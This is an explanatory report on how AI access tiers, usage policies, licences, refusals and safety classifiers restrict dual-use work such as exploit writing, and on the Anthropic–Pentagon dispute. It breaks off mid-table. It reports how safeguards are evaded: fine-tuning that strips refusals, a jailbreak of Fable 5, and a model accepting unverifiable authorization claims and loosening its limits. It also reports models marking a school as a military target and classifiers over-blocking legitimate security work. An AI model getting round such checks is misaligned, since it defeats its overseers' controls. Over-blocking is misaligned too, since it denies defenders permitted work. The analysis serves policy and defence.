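# How access terms and deployment models limit what people can do with AI

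## How a model reaches its users and who controls it

Developers of large AI models decide how other people can access them. Some keep a model inside the company, some sell access to it over the internet, and some publish it as a file that anyone can download. Written terms, automatic filters and identity checks restrict use further, so one person may get help with a task while another is refused, sometimes even when both use the same model. Most disputes about these limits concern dual-use skills, which can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Many of the cases involve computer security or biology.

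A model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical settings it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and everyone else depends on someone to run it for them.

### One task, several answers

An engineer who learns that the software behind her company's website has a security flaw may want to check whether an attacker could exploit it there. The usual way is to write a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw under controlled conditions, and run it before and after the repair. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access on a nearly identical task, using a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. When ordinary customers of GPT-5.5 made the request, either a filter stopped it or the model declined and offered substitutes, such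 as a scanner that checks the installed version. For customers whom OpenAI had vetted as defenders, the same model wrote a working exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

When asked to test a live server, GPT-5.5 declined even for vetted customers. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was giving to a limited group of critical-infrastructure defenders, went ahead. These are OpenAI's own examples, each based on a single prompt. Still, the difference has little to do with skill, since OpenAI writes that it trained this first Cyber model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

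Other companies have different limits. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block exploit development but allow customers to fix known flaws. An outside report showed that Fable 5 could still be made to demonstrate an exploit, and Anthropic then tested other models on the same task. All of them could do it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series with downloadable weights. The test covered only one flaw, so it doesn't show whether these models could exploit harder ones. But our engineer could plausibly get help from a weaker model that a stronger model's filters would block.

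### From the developer's own staff to a public download

Developers have roughly six ways to deploy a model. They differ in who holds the weights, who sees the users' requests, and who can change the model or take it away.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer |
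| Release to chosen partners | The developer, as a rule | The developer, on terms agreed with the partner | The developer, for one partner or for all |
| Hosted app or API | The developer | The developer; storage depends on the contract | The developer |
| Hosted through a cloud company | The developer, plus the cloud company where it runs the model | Whichever company operates the service | The developer and the cloud company |
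| Downloadable weights under a licence | Everyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, for that copy only |
| Full release with code and data | Everyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Each holder, who can also try to rebuild the model from scratch |

Internal use gives the developer the most control, since every user is an employee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a long-running model that had failed in ways earlier tests missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises an Axios report of November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered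 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known case of release to chosen partners. At first, only about 200 organisations could use Mythos, through a programme named Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Anthropic then released one underlying model as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5 for the partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later promised Mythos-class access to vetted security workers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, even an independent researcher who passes an identity check can now apply, so access has become an ordinary paid service with screening.

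Most people use hosted AI models, which run on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. They reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Customers receive the model's answers but never a copy of the model, so the provider can change it for everyone at once or withdraw it. For example, OpenAI has announced that it will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers who built on it will have to switch to something else.

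The cloud company that bills a customer for using a model may not be the company that runs it. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in and billing, while Anthropic operates the service and processes the requests. Under Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the service and processes the requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs the Claude models offered through Microsoft's Foundry, some of them on Microsoft's machines, but Fable and Mythos only on Anthropic's own.

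These arrangements also change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use it only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the requests for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. A company that requires zero data retention, meaning that the provider stores no requests or answers, cannot use Fable on Bedrock without a special exemption.

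Users who download a model's weights, known as open weights, hold a full copy of the model, usually under a licence with conditions on its use. If they run it on their own machines, nobody else sees their requests. The developer can stop distributing the file but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. People do this to adapt a model to their trade, but it can also remove the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests.

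A full release adds the source code, training data and documentation to the weights, as the non-profit collective EleutherAI did with its GPT-J model. The engineer with the flawed website gains almost nothing from the extra material, since the weights alone let her use all of the model's capabilities, but an auditor needs it to learn what went into the model. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that people commonly call both full releases and downloadable models "open source", although a developer who only makes a model downloadable has withheld some of this material.

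### Public weights and private computers

"Open" and "closed" usually describe a model's weights. Who operates the computer running the model is a separate question, and it may matter more to someone with confidential code.

Developers can publish a model's weights and also offer a hosted version, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) treats as a normal option. OpenAI, known mostly for closed models, has published open-weight ones under the name gpt-oss, and AWS hosts them on Bedrock beside the closed ones. A customer who uses gpt-oss there still sends every request to AWS's machines. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, however, the company keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss. For the models Microsoft hosts from its catalogue, Microsoft runs the machines and processes the requests, while each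 model's licence governs what customers may do with it.

An engineer who picks an open-weight model for secrecy gains little if she uses someone else's hosted copy. Like any provider, the host can also filter her requests or stop offering the model. But because the weights are open, she can move the same model to another host, or rent machines and run it herself.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the fullest early case for keeping a model behind an interface. It describes a model as both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work on a suitable computer. Publishing the file gives away both, whereas answering users' requests through an interface lets the developer keep the file and limit how people use the tool.

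Shevlane argues that developers can't publish only the safe part of a technology, because what they share gives people either too little know-how to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the code online and could use the full chatbot.

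Structured access aims both to prevent people from using an AI system harmfully, on purpose or by accident, and to stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. To prevent harmful use, a developer can build limits into the model or into the procedures for using it. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away those who want it for that purpose. To prevent modification and copying, the developer withholds the weights and training code, protects them from theft, and caps the number of queries so that users cannot easily train an imitation on the model's answers. Shevlane thinks both aims are necessary because AI is dual use on two levels: people can use an existing system for harm, and they can also modify a harmless system to make it harmful.

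Limits on use are easiest to enforce when the model runs on computers that the user does not control. Some software has to run locally, as in a self-driving car that cannot count on a connection, and Shevlane expects enforcement there to be "an uphill struggle". Hosting also lets a developer that holds the only copy of a model restrict or shut down the service later. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece on the same idea, Shevlane ties this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear they are already irreversible.

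Fine-tuning is one weak point. Several providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, and Shevlane hoped that the developer could vet such changes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can override safety training even when the weights are closed and the customer means no harm. Keeping the weights secret therefore achieves the second aim only if the developer also monitors the changes it lets customers make through the API.

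The political objection to structured access is that it gives power to companies that profit from selling access. Shevlane accepts this worry but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as the state does when it bans shops from selling alcohol to minors. Shevlane adds that publishing a model does not distribute power in the democratic sense either, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say over how others use it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help someone whom a company has refused access. Outside rule-setting is still patchy. Anthropic reviews applications for its most permissive cybersecurity tier together with the US government, but reserves the right to withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still classes structured access as a developer's decision about its own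 interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead, an arrangement that Shevlane's account already allowed for.

### From release to access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between publishing and withholding with a six-step scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders may not even know that a fully closed system exists. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, but their developers have less control over the risks. Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, based the scale on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. In the standard example of staged release, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator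 Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can add to hosting, an API or a download. Gating a download is unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, but Solaiman still considers it a somewhat useful barrier. The scale measures how much a developer makes available. It does not distinguish models hosted by their developer from those hosted by a cloud company, or show whether a given person can do anything with what is available.

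*Beyond Release* addresses that last gap. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model that is available and one that is accessible, and divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills, whether the user's age and country qualify) and utility (languages, the length of text the model can handle, documentation). Their comparison of four leading models from early 2025 shows how much availability and accessibility can differ. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it, even in compressed form, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. The chips for DeepSeek v3, also downloadable, cost $256,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not be downloaded, but it cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and users needed no AI chips of their own. For a small university lab, the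 closed model was easier to use, although the lab could not have inspected its weights.

The same applies to misuse. A user-friendly interface makes a model, open or closed, more useful to malicious people with few computer skills. High running costs deter some of them, but I would not rely heavily on cost to prevent misuse.

The expense of running a large model is a good reason to doubt that publishing it helps poorer researchers much, but it doesn't make publication harmless. One organisation with the hardware can host the model for thousands of others, and the published file remains available as chips get cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues also mention small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model that run on a personal computer.

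### Four questions that decide a case

Many models probably have the capability needed for the engineer's published flaw, since Anthropic's comparison included several that were well behind the frontier. The choice of model matters far more for an unknown flaw in well-defended software.

Whether the terms permit a task can depend more on who owns the system than on the technique used. OpenAI restricts Daybreak, its current trusted-access programme, to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Under Anthropic's verification programme, an approved engineer may test her own company's website, but her firm needs separate approval for her to do the same work for a client.

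A model's trained refusals remain in place when a provider lifts its filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for vetted customers, for whom OpenAI had removed the outer filter. Removing the filter therefore made little difference on these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. An engineer who runs an open-weight model on her own machine meets no outer filter unless she installs one, so only the trained refusals remain.

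Access to a hosted model depends on who the user is and which route they take. An independent researcher can apply for the lower Daybreak tier, Blue, and get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI reduces refusals only under the higher tier, Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Anthropic offers its verification programme to customers who use its own API, but those on Amazon Bedrock must first qualify for a further scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic has not yet made generally available. Whether someone can run an open-weight model depends on their hardware, their skill and whether the licence covers them.

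## Reading the terms: what policies, contracts and licences allow

A business that uses a hosted model usually accepts a contract, which covers matters such as ownership and account security, and a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The contract makes the policy binding. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, for example, customers may not breach OpenAI's policies or let their own users breach them. People who download a model's weights accept a licence instead.

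Providers often rewrite their policies. OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* gives 12 November as the date for Anthropic's, so a company that checked both in October should check them again. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company and shoppers who use a Claude chatbot on a shop's website. Few of those shoppers will have read the policy.

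### Forbidden purposes and conditional ones

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban certain uses of its models outright, including weapons development, real-money gambling, political campaigning and academic dishonesty, although some of these are legal in many countries.

Other clauses set a condition, often introduced by "without". A company can offer tailored legal or medical advice through OpenAI's models if a suitably licensed professional is involved. It can automate high-stakes decisions about housing, credit or jobs if a human reviews them. Police forces and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's prior approval.

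Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in areas such as law, medicine, lending and hiring before anyone relies on them. The affected person must also know that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review, where the law allows, for decisions that wholly favour the individual, which includes paying an insurance claim in full but not in part.

Two policies that look alike can treat the same customer differently. If OpenAI has approved a police force, an analyst there may use OpenAI's models for investigations, under conditions OpenAI sets. Anthropic's general policy bars the same analyst from using Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate or arrest someone, but allows its use for legal research.

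OpenAI also grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Readers therefore can't tell from the published policies alone what a particular army or ministry may do.

OpenAI used to approve far more uses in advance. According to the policy's change log, developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications until October 2022, and the next month OpenAI stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. The 2026 version provides for prior approval of national security work, law enforcement uses and companies that pass on access to the models.

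### Whose system it is

For the engineer who wants to test her company's website, the most important clause in Anthropic's usage policy is the ban on finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without authorization from the system's owner. Anthropic added its section on compromising computers and networks in August 2025, citing the risk of malware and large-scale abuse. Its *Usage policy update* still allows work done with the owner's consent.

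The current version exempts security research on systems that the user owns, operates or has the owner's authorization to test. It also exempts work within the scope of an authorized bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws. The exemption applies to the whole section, including items such as malware that do not mention authorization, so the rules are less strict than the list of bans alone suggests.

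OpenAI requires customers in its trusted-access programme to accept a separate cyber abuse policy, which defines abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The policy bans dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or "in excess of granted authorization".

The last one can apply to an honest professional. Suppose a retailer hires a tester to examine its online shop, and she finds a password there that also opens the payroll system. If she logs in to see how far an attacker could get, she has gone beyond what the retailer agreed to, unless the agreement covers payroll too. Our engineer has a similar problem with her own employer's website. The site may run on a rented server and send customers to another firm's payment page, and her employer cannot give permission on behalf of those firms. Before she opens the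 model, she should therefore have a document in which the owner names the permitted systems, dates and techniques.

Both providers apply the same principle to their own products. OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorization.

### Resale, rival models and excluded regions

OpenAI's business customers may not share login credentials with third parties or resell or lease access to their accounts. Since November 2026, platforms that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly have also needed its approval. Applications that use a model to power their own features do not, so a company can put a chatbot on its website but cannot sell general access to the underlying model without approval. Anthropic also bans unauthorized resale, and specifically mentions services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Resale undermines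 most of the other rules because providers cannot ban users they cannot identify.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict training on their models' outputs. Anthropic requires prior authorization to use outputs to train any AI model. OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own models or services, but it also bars customers from using OpenAI's models to write training tasks for such a model, score its answers or choose its data. The ban applies even if someone else does the training or the customer originally produced the outputs for another purpose. OpenAI still allows research, benchmarking and ordinary product development.

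A firm might want to train a small model on a hosted model's answers so that it can sort customer complaints cheaply. It needs permission to do this with Claude. With OpenAI's models, whether this is allowed depends on how the word "substitutes" is read. The small model would replace a service the firm could have kept buying from OpenAI, so a careful lawyer would ask OpenAI first.

OpenAI justifies the clause on safety grounds, saying that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the clause applies equally to rival models with no dangerous skills, so it also protects OpenAI's business.

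Regional clauses exclude people by where they are or who owns their company. Anthropic forbids users to access Claude, or give others access, outside its list of supported regions. In September 2025 it announced that it would also refuse companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported places such as China, even if the companies operate in a supported country like the UK.

Providers also reserve the right to withdraw access. OpenAI may withhold it if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal. Anthropic may warn users, or slow, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation, though it says a blocked request is not by itself a violation.

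### Licences for weights

The simplest licences impose few conditions. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence (Afonin 2026, *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*), which is a few paragraphs long and has been used by programmers for decades. Anyone may use, change, share and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. The licence doesn't ban any purposes, exclude any countries or limit company size, and the developer gives no warranty. An engineer who runs GLM-5.2 on her own machine has to obey the law but isn't bound by a usage policy.

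Many open-weight models come with custom terms. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes clauses that limit commercial use, forbid certain purposes, cap the volume of use, require the developer's branding or ban the training of competing models. Some licences also require users to publish anything they derive from the model on the same terms, which a company with trade secrets may not be able to accept.

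Meta's custom licence for Llama 3.1, from 2024, required users to follow an acceptable use policy. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model also needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. This threshold affected only the few companies large enough to compete with Meta.

What a custom licence allows can also depend on the project. Cooley advises companies to check separately whether they may fine-tune a model, redistribute the result or build it into a product for customers, since the terms for internal use may differ. If someone else has already modified the model, the company must also trace which earlier terms came with it.

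People who run a model themselves also lose protections that a hosted contract may include. Cooley points out that they may have no indemnity (a provider's promise to cover certain legal claims) if the model's output infringes a copyright or harms someone. They have to handle security, monitoring and content safeguards themselves. A company that hosts open weights for others may offer some of these protections, but its customers then have to comply with both the host's terms and the model's licence.

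### What a written rule can do alone

A rule gives the provider grounds to close an account or sue. It also deters people who have something to lose, such as the engineer, whose employer would rather buy another tool than breach a contract. Most legitimate businesses are in this position, and the terms may limit them more than any filter does.

For everyone else, the provider has to detect the breach and connect it to someone. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks that violated its policies since February 2024, including scams, covert influence operations and malicious cyber activity. The usual penalty was an account ban. The figure shows that OpenAI enforces its rules, but no one knows how many networks it missed. Banned users may also try to return. Anthropic forbids evading a ban through another account, but it can apply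 that rule only if it recognises the person behind the new account. The maker of a downloadable model has no account to close, so it would have to identify the user and go to court.

Anthropic's general policy forbids using Claude for weapons targeting and battlefield management, but Claude did not reliably refuse targeting requests in a test by the evaluation startup Vals. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Vals asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others to pick out military targets in drone and satellite images. The models rarely refused, and no safety classifier blocked a request. When told that the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school in Minab, Iran, as a target in 69 per cent of trials. A US strike had hit that school in February 2026, but the test did not show that any of the models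 had contributed to it.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that such uses were "very clearly against our rules" and that the company had banned users for them and would continue to do so. Anthropic said it had already begun developing further safeguards. Until those safeguards work, enforcing the ban depends on someone at the company noticing a violation.

### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

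Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a supplier's terms can bind a government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), most of the background is undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

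The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplied the model, but after deployment the company could not see the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down. If the department had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

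The department answered that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits on military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law required. He also said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. That would be a serious drawback for a commander in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) made the argument more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business but objected to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

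On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As the court later remarked, the department was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

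Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for public criticism, and had denied it due process. One of the laws concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

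On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

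The majority relied on Claude's trained behaviour as well as on Anthropic's written terms. Anthropic cannot enforce a contract clause inside the department's systems, but it does train each new version of the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That argument would apply to any supplier of a model that refuses some requests, so the ruling is worrying for other AI companies. Judge Lin had found a gap in the argument, because the department tests each new model before using it and its record did not explain why those tests would miss hidden changes.

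Both rulings stand for now. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Other federal agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing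 is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk and blamed its terms of service. He said the department was not using Claude for war activities, although CNBC reported that the department had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

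Both courts considered how far a government may go in punishing a supplier that insists on usage limits. Neither had to decide whether a government must obey limits it has accepted. Even Judge Lin left the department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. A usage policy therefore binds a government only for as long as the government agrees to it. Insisting on limits can be expensive for a supplier that depends on defence contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

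In late February 2026 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which bans using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Afonin reports that the contract also adds a technical limit by keeping the models in the cloud, because OpenAI reasons that autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Critics including *MIT Technology Review* objected that the wording forbids only what existing law and department policy already forbid, so the protection would weaken if those rules did. This may also be why the department could accept the agreement. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", and a ban on unlawful uses is compatible with that order.

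## How a hosted model blocks a request

A provider that hosts a model can check each request against its rules before the user gets an answer. For example, Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026: controls on who gets access, the model's own safety training, filters that run alongside the model, and later review of stored requests. It expects each to fail sometimes and relies on the combination.

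Suppose the engineer with the flawed website asks Fable 5 to write the proof of concept she needs.

### The account and the trained refusal

Before the model runs, Anthropic can check the engineer's account. It has neither banned nor vetted her, so she gets the standard safeguards.

Anthropic learns little from an ordinary account about the person behind it, so a criminal with a clean record and a new account looks much like a legitimate engineer. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

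The model itself may then decline, because Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, measures these refusals with the outer filters switched off. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Through the API, 94.7 per cent of its answers gave no harmful help. In Claude's own app, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to each conversation, 99.5 per cent did not. Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers as failures because they refused the request but then gave related practical detail.

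Trained refusals rarely get in the way of ordinary users. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.34 per cent of them in the app. But trained refusals miss roughly one harmful request in 19 on the API, and they weaken over a long conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It also accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. That is a serious weakness in security work, where authorization is often the only difference between a tester and an attacker.

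### The classifiers

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation.

In Fable 5.1 the cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system uses the results of both stages to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, variations that imitate known kinds of jailbreak, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks with many steps, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

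Anthropic built this system on classifiers it had long used to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces their development through two of the company's papers and reports that the version introduced early in 2026 catches harmful prompts more reliably and costs far less to run.

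Nearly all of Fable's protection against advanced cyber misuse comes from its classifiers. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and with safeguards off it wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Fable's classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test Anthropic tried, so Fable did about as well as the older model that answers blocked requests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the protection came from trained refusals. A provider can rely mainly on either layer, and lifting a filter for a vetted customer is easier than retraining a model.

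### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, according to how much more they offer attackers than defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
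| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The engineer's proof of concept falls into the second category, and a request to fix the same flaw falls into the fourth. The owner's letter authorizing her test makes no difference because the classifier cannot verify it. Anthropic concedes that context distinguishes the legitimate case from the harmful one here, but it blocks both.

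Defenders also lose help with some tasks in the first category. They regularly practise evading security software or moving data out of a network to test their own alarms. Anthropic prohibits both on Fable because real attackers use them so often. Some of the distinctions are narrow. For example, an analyst may use Fable to take malware apart but not to debug it.

The classification also depends on what other models can do. If many of them can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, so that someone fixes it. A flaw that only Fable could find is a reason to block the request. As other models improve, requests should therefore move from the second category to the third, even if Fable stays the same.

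These classifiers do not cover fraud without malware, evading checks that tell humans from bots, or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, and some users try to trick them. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. They miss fewer harmful requests this way, but they also block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless blocked requests the safety margin.

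The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material inside the margin, which was unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic says the jailbreak that preceded the June shutdown was of this kind. It responded by adding a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

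For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to another model. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model until its classifiers improved, delaying access for every user by weeks or months. That is a reasonable trade for people who write contracts or spreadsheets, but most of the burden fell on security workers and biologists.

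### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter blocks many people it shouldn't, because harmful requests are rare. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose users send a hosted model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the 10,094 blocked requests is harmful.

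This happens because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only one in 10,000. Harmless requests are so numerous that the false alarms from a small error rate on them outnumber the correct detections, even when the success rate on harmful requests is high.

Such a classifier gives each request a score, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The middle row of this table is the case above, and all three rows are hypothetical.

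| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
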